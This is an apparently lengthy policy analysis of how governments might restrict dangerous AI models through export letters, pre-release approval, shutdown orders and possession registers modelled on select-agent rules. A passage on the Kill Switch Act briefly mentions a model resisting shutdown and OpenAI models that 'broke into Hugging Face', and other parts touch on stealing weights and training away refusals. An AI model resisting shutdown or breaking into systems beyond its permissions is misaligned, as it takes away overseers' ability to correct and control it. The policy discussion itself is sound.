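Even if access to a model can be an export, each of the letter's two grounds has problems. One ground, Section 744.22, concerns military intelligence services in a short list of countries. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities could give BIS a factual reason to worry about those services. But the letter applied to all foreigners, including a nurse in Denmark and a Canadian engineer at Anthropic, which Mayer Brown considers unprecedented.

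The emerging-technology section does not have this geographical limit. But the four members of Congress pointed out that it requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler testified that there was no interagency review, which is a serious problem for Commerce unless it can show that an interim control is exempt.

The letter also did not explain which controlled products the models were needed to develop, produce or use, although the definition of "technology" depends on this. The definition does mention "models", but Mayer Brown notes that the word has been there since at least 1996, long before today's chatbots existed.

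On June 15, before the text of the letter was public, Rozenshtein called the government's legal position plausible. The text made that position look weaker, because the letter's grounds were much narrower than its prohibition. A court might still uphold part of the order, particularly the restriction on sending the weights to people connected with the listed countries, but the ban on all foreign access would be much harder to defend.

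Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead have used a temporary category for items not yet on the control list, and published the technical features that made a model dangerous. Other companies would then have known whether the rule applied to them. The Treasury Department has sanctions powers that cover some cloud services, but the underlying law protects "informational materials", and a model's answers might qualify.

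### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority to regulate foreign people's access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* traces the proposal to a perceived gap in BIS's powers over cloud computing that became more obvious after the government restricted chip exports.

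According to Timewell, the House has twice passed versions of the bill, but both stalled in the Senate. Timewell adds that the bill would create a separate category of remote access with its own controls, rather than redefine "export" to include remote use, which is a common misconception.

Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes laws to settle doubts about existing law. Even if the bill passed, BIS would still need to show that a particular model was subject to its rules and decide which foreign users needed a licence.

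The November chip rule avoids the issue in a different way. Chips have to be shipped to a foreign data centre, so BIS can make its permission depend on who will later use them over the internet. A model on a server in Virginia stays there when someone in Paris asks it a question, so there is no shipment for BIS to put conditions on.

### What a nationality rule costs

A rule based on nationality is hard to follow. Anthropic knew its users' email addresses and payment details, but a French citizen may live in the United States and pay with an American credit card. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Business customers might also have to check their own employees. These checks would take time and money, and companies would have to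 store sensitive information about millions of people.

The rule also affects the people who make AI safer, since many researchers at American AI companies are foreign. Rozenshtein warns that the order could have kept some of them from fixing the problem that worried the government. He also thinks such rules would, over time, make it harder for American laboratories to hire the people they need. The June 26 exemption restored the foreign staff's access to Mythos but did not mention their access to Fable.

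Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. A restriction based on it would not stop an American criminal, and a foreign intelligence service could use an American's account. The distillation campaigns against Anthropic had already shown how easily resellers could run thousands of accounts under false names. Yet the order cut off users in allied countries. An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying rivals the best models keeps the United States ahead.

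A narrower rule could reduce these drawbacks. BIS could list particular organisations and countries, as it usually does in is-informed letters, and require extra checks only for dangerous functions. This would make evasion easier, but most users would keep their access.

### An owner that wants to publish

In case C, the company plans to publish its own weights. Under the present rules, it normally needs no export licence, even if the model is far above the old 10^26 threshold. BIS could still send it an is-informed letter before the release.

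It is unclear whether such a letter would work against a determined owner. The company could argue that the regulations stop covering weights as soon as they are public. BIS could answer that the upload was an illegal export because the weights were still private when it began. Few executives would want to risk up to 20 years in prison to test the question, so the letter might stop the release whichever argument is correct.

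The letter would have to arrive before the developer published the weights, though. Anthropic received its order three days after releasing Fable and could comply within hours because the model ran on servers it controlled. If Anthropic had instead published the weights on June 9, people around the world could have had copies by June 12, and a licence requirement addressed to Anthropic would not have removed them.

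## Approval before release and orders to shut a model down

A government that wants to stop a company from publishing dangerous weights has to act before they are uploaded. Approval regulation bars the company from training or releasing a model until an authority has cleared it, so the government does not have to act faster than the company.

Governments already require approval before aircraft and new medicines are released, and can withdraw them afterwards. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a similar plan for AI, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in June 2026. Qualified outsiders would have to test models for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable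 risk.

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law requiring approval before a general-purpose AI model is released. China comes closer. Since 2023, companies there have had to complete a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. Those rules largely cover the content that services show Chinese users, and they did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.

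### The steps of an approval

An approval law first has to define which models need approval. Most proposals go by the computing power used in training, often with the same 10^26 threshold as the old export entry. Testing a model's abilities measures the danger more directly, but it can't be done before the model exists.

The company then submits its evidence, such as results from hacking tests and a description of its safeguards. The authority may repeat the tests itself or rely on private testers. It also needs a deadline for its decision, and the law has to specify whether a missed deadline counts as approval or refusal. An overworked authority will let dangerous models through if it counts as approval, but the authority can block a model by doing nothing if it counts as refusal.

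The authority also needs a standard for acceptable risk, since no useful model is free of risk. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, offers one possible standard. Private assessors would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This comparison is sensible, but it depends on a small chance of disaster that nobody can measure well. A company that the authority rules against also needs a quick appeal, because a model can be out of date within months.

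Under approval regulation, a company must persuade the authority to approve a model before putting it on the market. If the government can only order shutdowns, the company can release the model without permission and keep it on the market until an official acts.

### Approval at training, hosted release and publication

An authority could require approval before training. If it refused, there would be no weights for an employee to steal or for the owner to publish. But the authority would be judging a plan, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it exists. Permission to train also does not restrict what the company does with the finished weights, so the company in case C could get permission, train its model and publish it the next day.

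Requiring approval before hosted release lets the authority test the actual model. This requirement can deal with case C if the authority allows hosted access on condition that the company keeps the weights private, or if the law treats publishing the weights as another kind of release.

A company with approval to offer a model through hosted access should still need separate approval to publish the weights, because the evidence for hosted access may be irrelevant to publication. The company might show that its filters block hacking requests and that its staff quickly close abusive accounts, but neither protection works on a downloaded copy. Before approving publication, the authority would need to test the model without those filters and after someone had tried to train away its refusals.

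A rule that applied only to publication would not cover hosted models, so it would cost less to administer and affect fewer products. It would do nothing about criminals who misuse a hosted model or rivals who distil it.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary review. It told agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

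A developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before others get the model.

The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for developing, publishing or releasing a model. It therefore lacks several parts of an approval system, including a standard that a model must meet and an official with the power to refuse approval. It also gives companies no right that they could enforce in court.

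Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the order does not define "trusted partner" or limit how long partners can have early access. Press reports of a 30-day wait before public release are probably wrong, because a model could stay with the government and a few partners for much longer. The essay also cites reports that officials first planned a 90-day review but shortened it to satisfy the industry.

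In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warns that the order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The first gap matters most in case C, because a company determined to publish its weights can decline to take part.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

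The government intervened in a model release before finishing the framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

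OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26. The company had been showing the model to officials for about a month and knew it might have to stage the release. But it had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this should not become the normal process because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses. The government agreed to a broad launch on July 8, and the launch followed the next day, 13 days after the preview began, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

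The framework is still secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials met their August 1 deadline but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. The government released 132 pages in September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost everything of interest was blacked out. In November the government declined to produce key documents, despite an earlier agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

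The secrecy leaves basic questions open. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect testing by Britain's AISI.

### Whether the framework amounts to licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, in which the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. Companies can legally refuse to cooperate, but they have seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic's models off the market ten days after the president signed the order.

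Administration officials, by contrast, stress that the framework is voluntary and describe it as a balance between American leadership in AI and security, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. The text of the order supports them. Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence without a statute to support it, and the order cites none.

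Conner is largely right about the practical effect on the biggest developers of hosted models. OpenAI held back a finished product at the government's request and released it widely only after officials agreed. His claim that the government punishes companies for not complying is harder to establish. The framework did not exist when Commerce acted against Anthropic, and Commerce said it was responding to the model's risks.

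Even if this is licensing in practice, it depends on companies' fear of what the government might do. A company that ignored the framework and published its weights would not break any approval rule. The government would have to find another way to stop it in time, such as an export letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June intervention the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release.

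### What statutes and bills would require of an owner who wants to publish

Two laws in force and three bills in Congress deal with powerful models more directly, but none of them requires a company to get permission before it publishes a model's weights.

| Law or bill | What it covers | Duty to secure weights | What the owner must do to publish | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes, through the company's safety plan | Publish a report | Up to $1 million per violation |
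| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Yes | Notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies | Yes, through the company's safety plan | Publish a report and obey any emergency order | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order |
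| Risk Evaluation Act | Models above 10^26 operations | No | Take part in government testing | At least $1 million a day |
| Kill Switch Act | Hosted systems that cost over $100 million in computing power and earn at least $500 million a year | No | Nothing specific | Up to $20 million a day for breaking a shutdown order |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and giving others a copy counts as a release. A company can be fined for publishing a dangerous model if its plan rules that out. But the company writes the plan and can change it if it publishes its reasons, so an owner that is honest about the danger may still be free to publish the model.

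The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not if their models pose systemic risk. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2026. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

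The FRONTIER Act resembles SB 53 but adds yearly audits. The largest developers would also have to hire a private organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their precautions continually. If a company already hosted a model and then released its weights, it might have to assess the risk again and publish a new report, but it would not have to wait for approval. The bill would stop states from imposing similar duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says this provision targets laws in California, New York and Illinois.

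The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would ban the release of a covered model, expressly including an open-source release, unless the developer took part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights, and would give the developer a report on the risks. The bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer that had cooperated could release the model however serious the reported risks were.

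The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill (2026), would apply only to companies that offer a system through a hosted service or similar connection, so it would not cover a company that only published weights. The Department of Homeland Security could change the definition of a covered company by rule, and would have to consider how companies make their weights available.

None of the three bills is known to have become law by early December 2026. PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview* listed the Risk Evaluation Act as still in a Senate committee in June. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that Congress had not reached a consensus on federal AI rules. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, though members can reintroduce them.

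### Legal duties to secure weights

Trade secret law does not require owners to guard model weights, though a careless owner can lose its claim. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to explain in their safety plans how they protect unreleased weights. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule and would also require companies to report a theft within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. Both apply even to outdated frontier models that no longer earn their owners much.

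These duties apply to case A and hardly affect case C. The FRONTIER Act requires protection against *unauthorised* transfer of private weights, and an owner that publishes its own weights has authorised the transfer. Under Europe's voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, protection should last until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

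A testing programme can also create new targets for theft. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract attackers. The Risk Evaluation Act would increase this danger if the Energy Department asked for the weights themselves and secured them less well than the developer does.

### How a shutdown order would work

Officials can shut down a hosted model fairly easily because they know which company to contact, and the company can stop its servers or tell its cloud providers to do so. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep this ability and would let Homeland Security order them to use it.

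Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text is narrower because the government must first determine that an incident has occurred. Such incidents include a model resisting a shutdown, or unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. This requirement suits a model that escapes human control, like the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, but is a poor fit for a model that follows instructions and that criminals might soon misuse.

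The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act before harm occurs, but only if the Secretary finds an imminent risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Suppose the Secretary learns on Wednesday that a company plans to publish a dangerous hacking model on Friday. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on Thursday, without hearing from the company first if there was no time.

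The company would have ten days to request a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts. A person who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

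This would be the strongest answer to case C in any of the five laws and bills, because it could stop the upload. But it would work only if officials learned of the plan beforehand, and the company would not have to tell them. The company could publish its required report at the same time as the weights.

The order would lose most of its force once the model's weights were published. It would cover altered versions of the model and new models trained on its answers, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. A stranger who had downloaded the weights before the order would not be acting together with the developer, and could keep running them.

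The government could ask Hugging Face and similar sites to remove the file, and cloud companies to stop running it. This would inconvenience casual users, but people with their own hardware could keep running it. Lieu referred to closed-weight models when he called for action in August, according to his office's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

### Delay

Critics worry that approval will be too slow for a fast-moving industry. The 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 was short, but it kept the model from both attackers and businesses that wanted to use it for defence. Early access for trusted partners reduces this drawback if the government chooses the partners well.

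Strict deadlines also help, though those in the FRONTIER Act are not very short. A mistaken provisional order could last 45 days, compared with 18 days for the order against Anthropic, and courts could hear only constitutional claims during those 45 days. Earlier review by a judge would be a useful addition.

But 30 days may not be enough to test a new model properly, so a review that short can miss dangers. A short review is reasonable for a hosted model, which officials can still withdraw after release, but publishing the weights justifies a longer one.

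### Poor measures of danger

Better training methods can improve a model without a similar increase in computing power, so a fixed computing threshold may miss some dangerous models, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes. The Risk Evaluation Act would let the Energy Department propose a new definition, subject to approval by Congress. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could only raise the 10^26 threshold, although more efficient training is a reason to lower it.

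Direct tests of hacking ability are better, but they also misclassify some models. Suppose an authority tests 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and its tests flag 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. It will flag 9 dangerous models and 99 safe ones, and miss one dangerous model. Only about 8% of the flagged models will be dangerous, so the authority should usually test a flagged model further before refusing approval. A pass gives less protection when the owner is about to publish the weights.

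Daniel Ho of Stanford University recommends combining tests before release with incident reports afterwards, so that the government can learn from what the tests missed. If a model's weights have been published, the reports could improve only decisions about later releases, because published weights cannot be recalled.

Secrecy makes errors harder to find. The NSA has a good reason to hide some test questions, because developers could train their models to do well on them. It could still publish the general method and the level of ability that brings a model under review. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to apply any published methods before making a final order, but it would not require the Secretary to publish any.

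### Political favour

An official who can delay a product worth billions of dollars can also reward friends and punish enemies. Conner imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while excluding the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested. He does not claim that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect such favoritism while the rules stay secret.

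Conner wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps the power for Congress to overrule a restriction. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei, who wants the government to have a blocking power, also asks for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

The FRONTIER Act contains several of these protections. Each order would have to give reasons and state what would end it. Congress would get a copy within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders, with some redactions. The bill would also stop officials from using other laws, such as export controls, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe, though they might avoid this rule by giving a different reason for the restriction.

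However, the Secretary of Commerce would make the final decision alone. The bill creates an under secretary for AI security, whom the Secretary would appoint and have to consult but could overrule. A politically motivated Secretary would have to leave a better record than the June letter did, but could still act first and defend the decision later. An independent commission would be harder for one administration to control.

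### Entrenchment of large companies

Requiring approval can protect the companies that already lead the market, because they can afford lawyers and tests that new competitors cannot. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance, and *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes that accusation. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to examine its proposal carefully, but it does not show that the danger is unreal.

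Keeping the framework secret makes the problem worse. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that only large companies have read the rules, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Just Security notes that one law firm responded to the missing criteria for "trusted partners" by advising companies to approach the agencies early. Small developers are less likely to have contacts at those agencies. Publishing the rules would remove part of this advantage with little downside, since the test questions could stay secret.

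Restrictions on publication would fall hardest on companies whose business depends on open weights. Another essay in Just Security argues that ending American open-weight development would push users around the world towards Chinese models and probably would not slow China's progress. This is a strong objection to a general ban, but a weaker one to a rule covering only models clearly more dangerous than any already available to download.

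Exemptions for small companies can also reduce the burden, but a small company can publish a dangerous model as widely as a large one. The FRONTIER Act handles this fairly well. It would limit audits to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and continuous assessment to those that spend at least $10 billion, but emergency orders could apply to a frontier developer of any size. The Kill Switch Act would exempt any company whose covered systems earn less than $500 million a year, however dangerous those systems are.

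## Rules on who may possess a dangerous item

A possession rule makes it unlawful to hold an item without registration or clearance, even for the item's owner. It applies for as long as anyone has the item, whereas approval regulation applies when a company trains or releases a model. The United States has no possession rule for model weights, but for more than twenty years it has had one for dangerous pathogens and toxins, which the law calls select agents. The health and agriculture departments enforce it together through the Federal Select Agent Program.

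### From controlling transfers to controlling possession

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by mail and misled the supplier about his laboratory. Keeping plague bacteria at home was not itself a federal crime, so prosecutors had to charge him over the lies, and he was convicted of fraud. The Federal Select Agent Program begins its account of its own history with this case.

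In 1996 Congress told the health department to regulate transfers of listed agents. Laboratories that shipped or received these agents had to register. A laboratory that kept anthrax in a freezer and never sent it anywhere did not have to register, so the government had no full record of who held what.

In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores, killing five people and making 17 others ill. A rule about shipments does little to stop an attacker who already works with the agent. Within weeks of the attacks, the USA PATRIOT Act barred certain people, including anyone convicted of a serious crime, from possessing select agents. In 2002, another law required almost everyone who held a select agent to register.

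In *Catching bugs*, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) studied these rules for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, to see what AI regulators could learn from them. They criticise the government for acting only after each incident, and suspect that equally strict AI rules might also have to wait for a disaster or a near miss.

### How the rules work

A university that wants to study live anthrax first checks the list of select agents, which officials review at least every two years. The list had 68 entries at the end of 2024, counting subtypes separately, and the government revised it in January 2025. Anthrax is one of the Tier 1 agents, those with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, so the university would have extra security duties.

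The university then applies to register, and must name the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years and covers only the agents it names. At the end of 2024, 230 organisations were registered, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for that year, the latest available. Just over a third were academic, and 119 were registered for Tier 1 agents.

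The FBI checks each person who wants access. It searches electronic records for legal grounds to refuse, such as a serious conviction, unlawful drug use or unlawful presence in the country. The law also bars nationals of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had clearance. Based on the FBI's checks, the programme barred 18 people that year, seven of them for being in the country unlawfully.

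The university must also have a security plan against theft, a safety plan against infection and a plan for responding to incidents. It has to practise these plans every year and keep an inventory. Some experiments need separate permission, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it.

The programme must approve any transfer of a sample to another laboratory before it happens, and the recipient must be registered. Officials approved 231 transfers in 2024, and laboratories completed 188. The university must report any theft, loss or release immediately. Releases include workers' exposures inside the laboratory, which helps explain why the programme received 273 reports of releases that year, along with nine of losses and none of thefts.

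Inspectors return at least once between renewals, often without warning. The programme can suspend or revoke a registration, and the government can impose civil fines. Knowingly possessing a select agent without registration carries up to five years in prison, or up to ten for a person in one of the barred groups.

### How well the rules have worked

The programme reports that since it began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died, and no member of the public has fallen ill, because of work with select agents in a regulated laboratory. This is encouraging, but such harm would be rare even under weaker rules, and the programme is reporting on itself.

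Anderson-Samways and Acharya give more direct evidence that officials use their powers. Between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, the programme suspended or revoked ten registrations. From 2014 to 2021 it received 113 requests for experiments that might need special permission. Only 20 needed it, and officials refused eight of those. These figures show that the programme stops some risky work, but they don't measure how many accidents or attacks it has prevented. The three former officials the researchers interviewed thought registration worked well, but all three had worked on the programme.

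A study of about 2,250 violations found that unannounced inspections turned up more of the serious ones. Two of the former officials said that laboratories tidied up before a scheduled visit.

#### Insiders

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory in Maryland, had sent the 2001 letters. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the spores came from.

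If the FBI was right, registration would not have stopped the attack, because Ivins worked for a legitimate laboratory and had permission to handle anthrax. A records check can reveal a past conviction but not a new grievance or a decline in someone's mental health. Ivins kept working at the laboratory for years after the new checks began.

In 2010 President Obama ordered the creation of Tier 1. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must now assess people's suitability before giving them access, and keep watching for warning signs afterwards. The order, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also acknowledges that heavy burdens on registered researchers could discourage legitimate work.

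#### Shipping and storage

In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade. Dugway had irradiated the spores and believed they were dead. Dead anthrax is not a select agent, so the shipments did not go through the approval process. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that Dugway ignored its own tests, which had indicated a problem.

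Controls on storage have also failed. In 2014 government scientists clearing out a cold room in Maryland found unregistered vials of smallpox from the 1950s. A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) counted at least 100 discoveries of select agents in places not registered to have them, and would add a duty to report these finds. The register is therefore incomplete even for physical objects.

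#### The cost to research

Scientists feared that the rules would drive people out of the field. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and Casman tested this in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared American research papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the 2001 and 2002 laws. To see which changes might have happened without the laws, they also examined papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent.

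The field grew after 2002, with more papers, more authors and more collaboration between institutions. But researchers publishing on anthrax and Ebola also left the field faster than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. The largest change was that each paper took roughly two to five times as much research money as before.

The rules probably account for part of that increase. But the government also put far more money into biodefence after 2001, and some of it paid for buildings and equipment that would not produce papers for years. A sudden rise in funding can therefore lower the number of papers per dollar even without new rules. The study is stronger evidence that research did not collapse than it is of exactly how much the regulations cost.

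Other evidence suggests that the rules do burden researchers. In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had paid for security upgrades out of research funds. Registration can also take years. One of the seven new applications the programme approved in 2024 dated from 2019. An AI model could be several generations out of date after such a wait.

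### The same rules for model weights

A possession rule for weights would have to settle who registers, what goes on the list and what counts as a transfer.

Anyone holding a copy of listed weights would have to register, including the company that trained the model, the cloud companies whose machines store or run it, and any outside tester or partner with its own copy. Customers who only send questions to a hosted model would not have to register, because they never hold the weights. This is a large advantage over the June order against Anthropic, since the company would not have to find out each user's nationality.

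The list would work better if it described a level of ability, such as breaking into a hardened network without human help, instead of naming models. Because a company cannot measure a model's abilities before training it, the company could register once it plans to pass a threshold of computing power, then apply to have the finished model taken off the list if tests show it is not dangerous.

A transfer would mean sending a copy to another organisation or to any machine that the registration does not cover. Companies run a model on many chips at once and constantly load new copies, so approving each copy would be pointless. Publishing the weights would be a transfer to everyone, including people who are not registered, so it would be unlawful while the model was on the list.

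The other steps carry over more easily:

| Select agent rule | Possible equivalent for weights |
|---|---|
| FBI check and suitability review | Clearance for employees who can copy the weights or change their security settings |
| Security plan and inventory | Limits on outgoing data, and records of where each copy is and who has opened it |
| Permission for risky experiments | Permission to train the model further on hacking, or to remove its refusals |
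| Inspection | Unannounced checks of access records, and attempts by inspectors to steal a harmless test file |
| Report of theft or loss | Report of any suspected copying, perhaps within the 72 hours that the FRONTIER Act proposes |
| Prison for unregistered possession | Prison for knowingly holding listed weights without registration |

Anderson-Samways and Acharya see the programme as a precedent for licensing AI research and development as well as finished products, because a dangerous model can leak before its release. They would require licences only for the most dangerous models, so that ordinary developers are not affected. They also think government inspectors can do technical work well if they receive regular training and outside advice, but warn that AI experts would be harder to hire than microbiologists.

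A register of who holds a dangerous model's weights could be manageable as long as the weights stay private. The select agent programme manages 230 organisations and fewer than 9,000 people. Only a few companies have trained models near the level of GPT-6.2 Astra, so a register might be smaller even if it included their cloud providers and testers. Registering everyone who has downloaded a popular open-weight model would be a much larger task.

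### Where the comparison is weakest

#### Copies

An inventory may show that a vial has been stolen, but it would not show that a file has been copied, because the original stays where it was. A company would learn of the theft only from its access records or unusual network traffic, and a skilled thief might alter the records.

The difference is smaller than it appears, because bacteria also multiply. A researcher could remove a trace of anthrax too small to show up in any inventory and grow more of it elsewhere. But growing it takes skill and equipment, and the thief has to carry the sample out in person. A copied file is identical to the original, and the thief can send it to another continent.

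A model's large size makes it a little easier to protect from theft. A model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte if each weight uses eight bits. Sending that much over a connection limited to 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, so a company that strictly limits outgoing traffic would have time to notice the transfer. Limiting traffic does not help if an employee can copy the weights to a portable drive.

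#### Names and capabilities

A list of named items suits items whose danger stays much the same, which is only partly true even of pathogens. Anderson-Samways and Acharya regard the fixed list as the programme's main weakness, because it covers germs already known to be dangerous and largely misses those someone could engineer. They also report that, by 2016, laboratories had destroyed microbe collections in 13 documented cases because it was unclear whether the microbes belonged to a listed species.

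Anderson-Samways and Acharya think Canada does better. Its laboratories need a licence to work with human pathogens generally, and research laboratories must assess whether their work could make a pathogen more dangerous. Canada also keeps a list of especially sensitive agents, but these account for only 0.2% of the regulated work. They recommend a similar mixture for AI, with fixed rules for known dangers and case-by-case assessment for the rest.

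Assessing an item's danger is hard, though. In 2010 a National Research Council committee concluded that predicting a pathogen's danger from its genes would not be reliable enough for regulation for decades. Nobody can read a model's abilities directly from its weights either, but testers can run the model and see what it does. Testing a new virus on a human population would be unethical.

Test results still depend on the tester's budget and on the software around the model. Better software might let an old model complete attacks that it failed a year earlier, so the weights on someone's disk could cross the legal threshold even though nobody had changed them. The law would need to give holders notice and time to register, which would also give a malicious holder time to hide a copy.

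#### Fine-tuning and new items

Fine-tuning a model, compressing it, or merging it with another model produces a new set of weights. If the law listed one exact file, it would not cover a copy with a single number changed.

Under the select agent rules, a laboratory can ask officials to exempt a weakened strain that no longer poses a severe threat. If anyone restores the strain's virulence, the exemption no longer applies to it. A rule for model weights could likewise cover every model made from a listed one, exempt new versions that tests showed were safe, and end the exemption if someone trained the dangerous ability back in.

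A rule on who may possess a dangerous model would work reasonably well for a registered company that keeps records of its training. It is much harder to apply to a hobbyist who downloads a harmless-looking model of unknown origin. A developer could also start with an unlisted model and make it dangerous through further training, perhaps without testing its hacking ability. Criminal penalties should therefore depend on whether the person knew the model was dangerous, and anyone who does a large amount of further training should have a separate duty to test the result.

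Dugway Proving Ground shipped live anthrax because it thought irradiation had killed the spores. The developer of an open-weight model that refuses hacking requests could make the same mistake by assuming that training it to refuse has made it safe to distribute. Before officials exempt such a model, they should try to remove its refusals, as a malicious recipient would.

### Banning weights that are already public

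The hardest case is a model found to be dangerous after its weights are public. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one.

A ban on possession would first have to define the forbidden item. The Atlantic Council raises this problem about a possible ban on Chinese open models, which might or might not cover an American company running a model on its own servers, or a version that an American start-up had improved. The United States had not adopted such a ban as of October, according to Zhou (2026), *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. A ban based on capability would avoid some questions about origin, but officials would still have to decide which altered versions remained dangerous.

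The government would then have to tell holders about the ban and give them time to delete their copies or register. Researchers and security companies would need a way to keep using the model lawfully. People who had paid for equipment or built products around it might ask for compensation.

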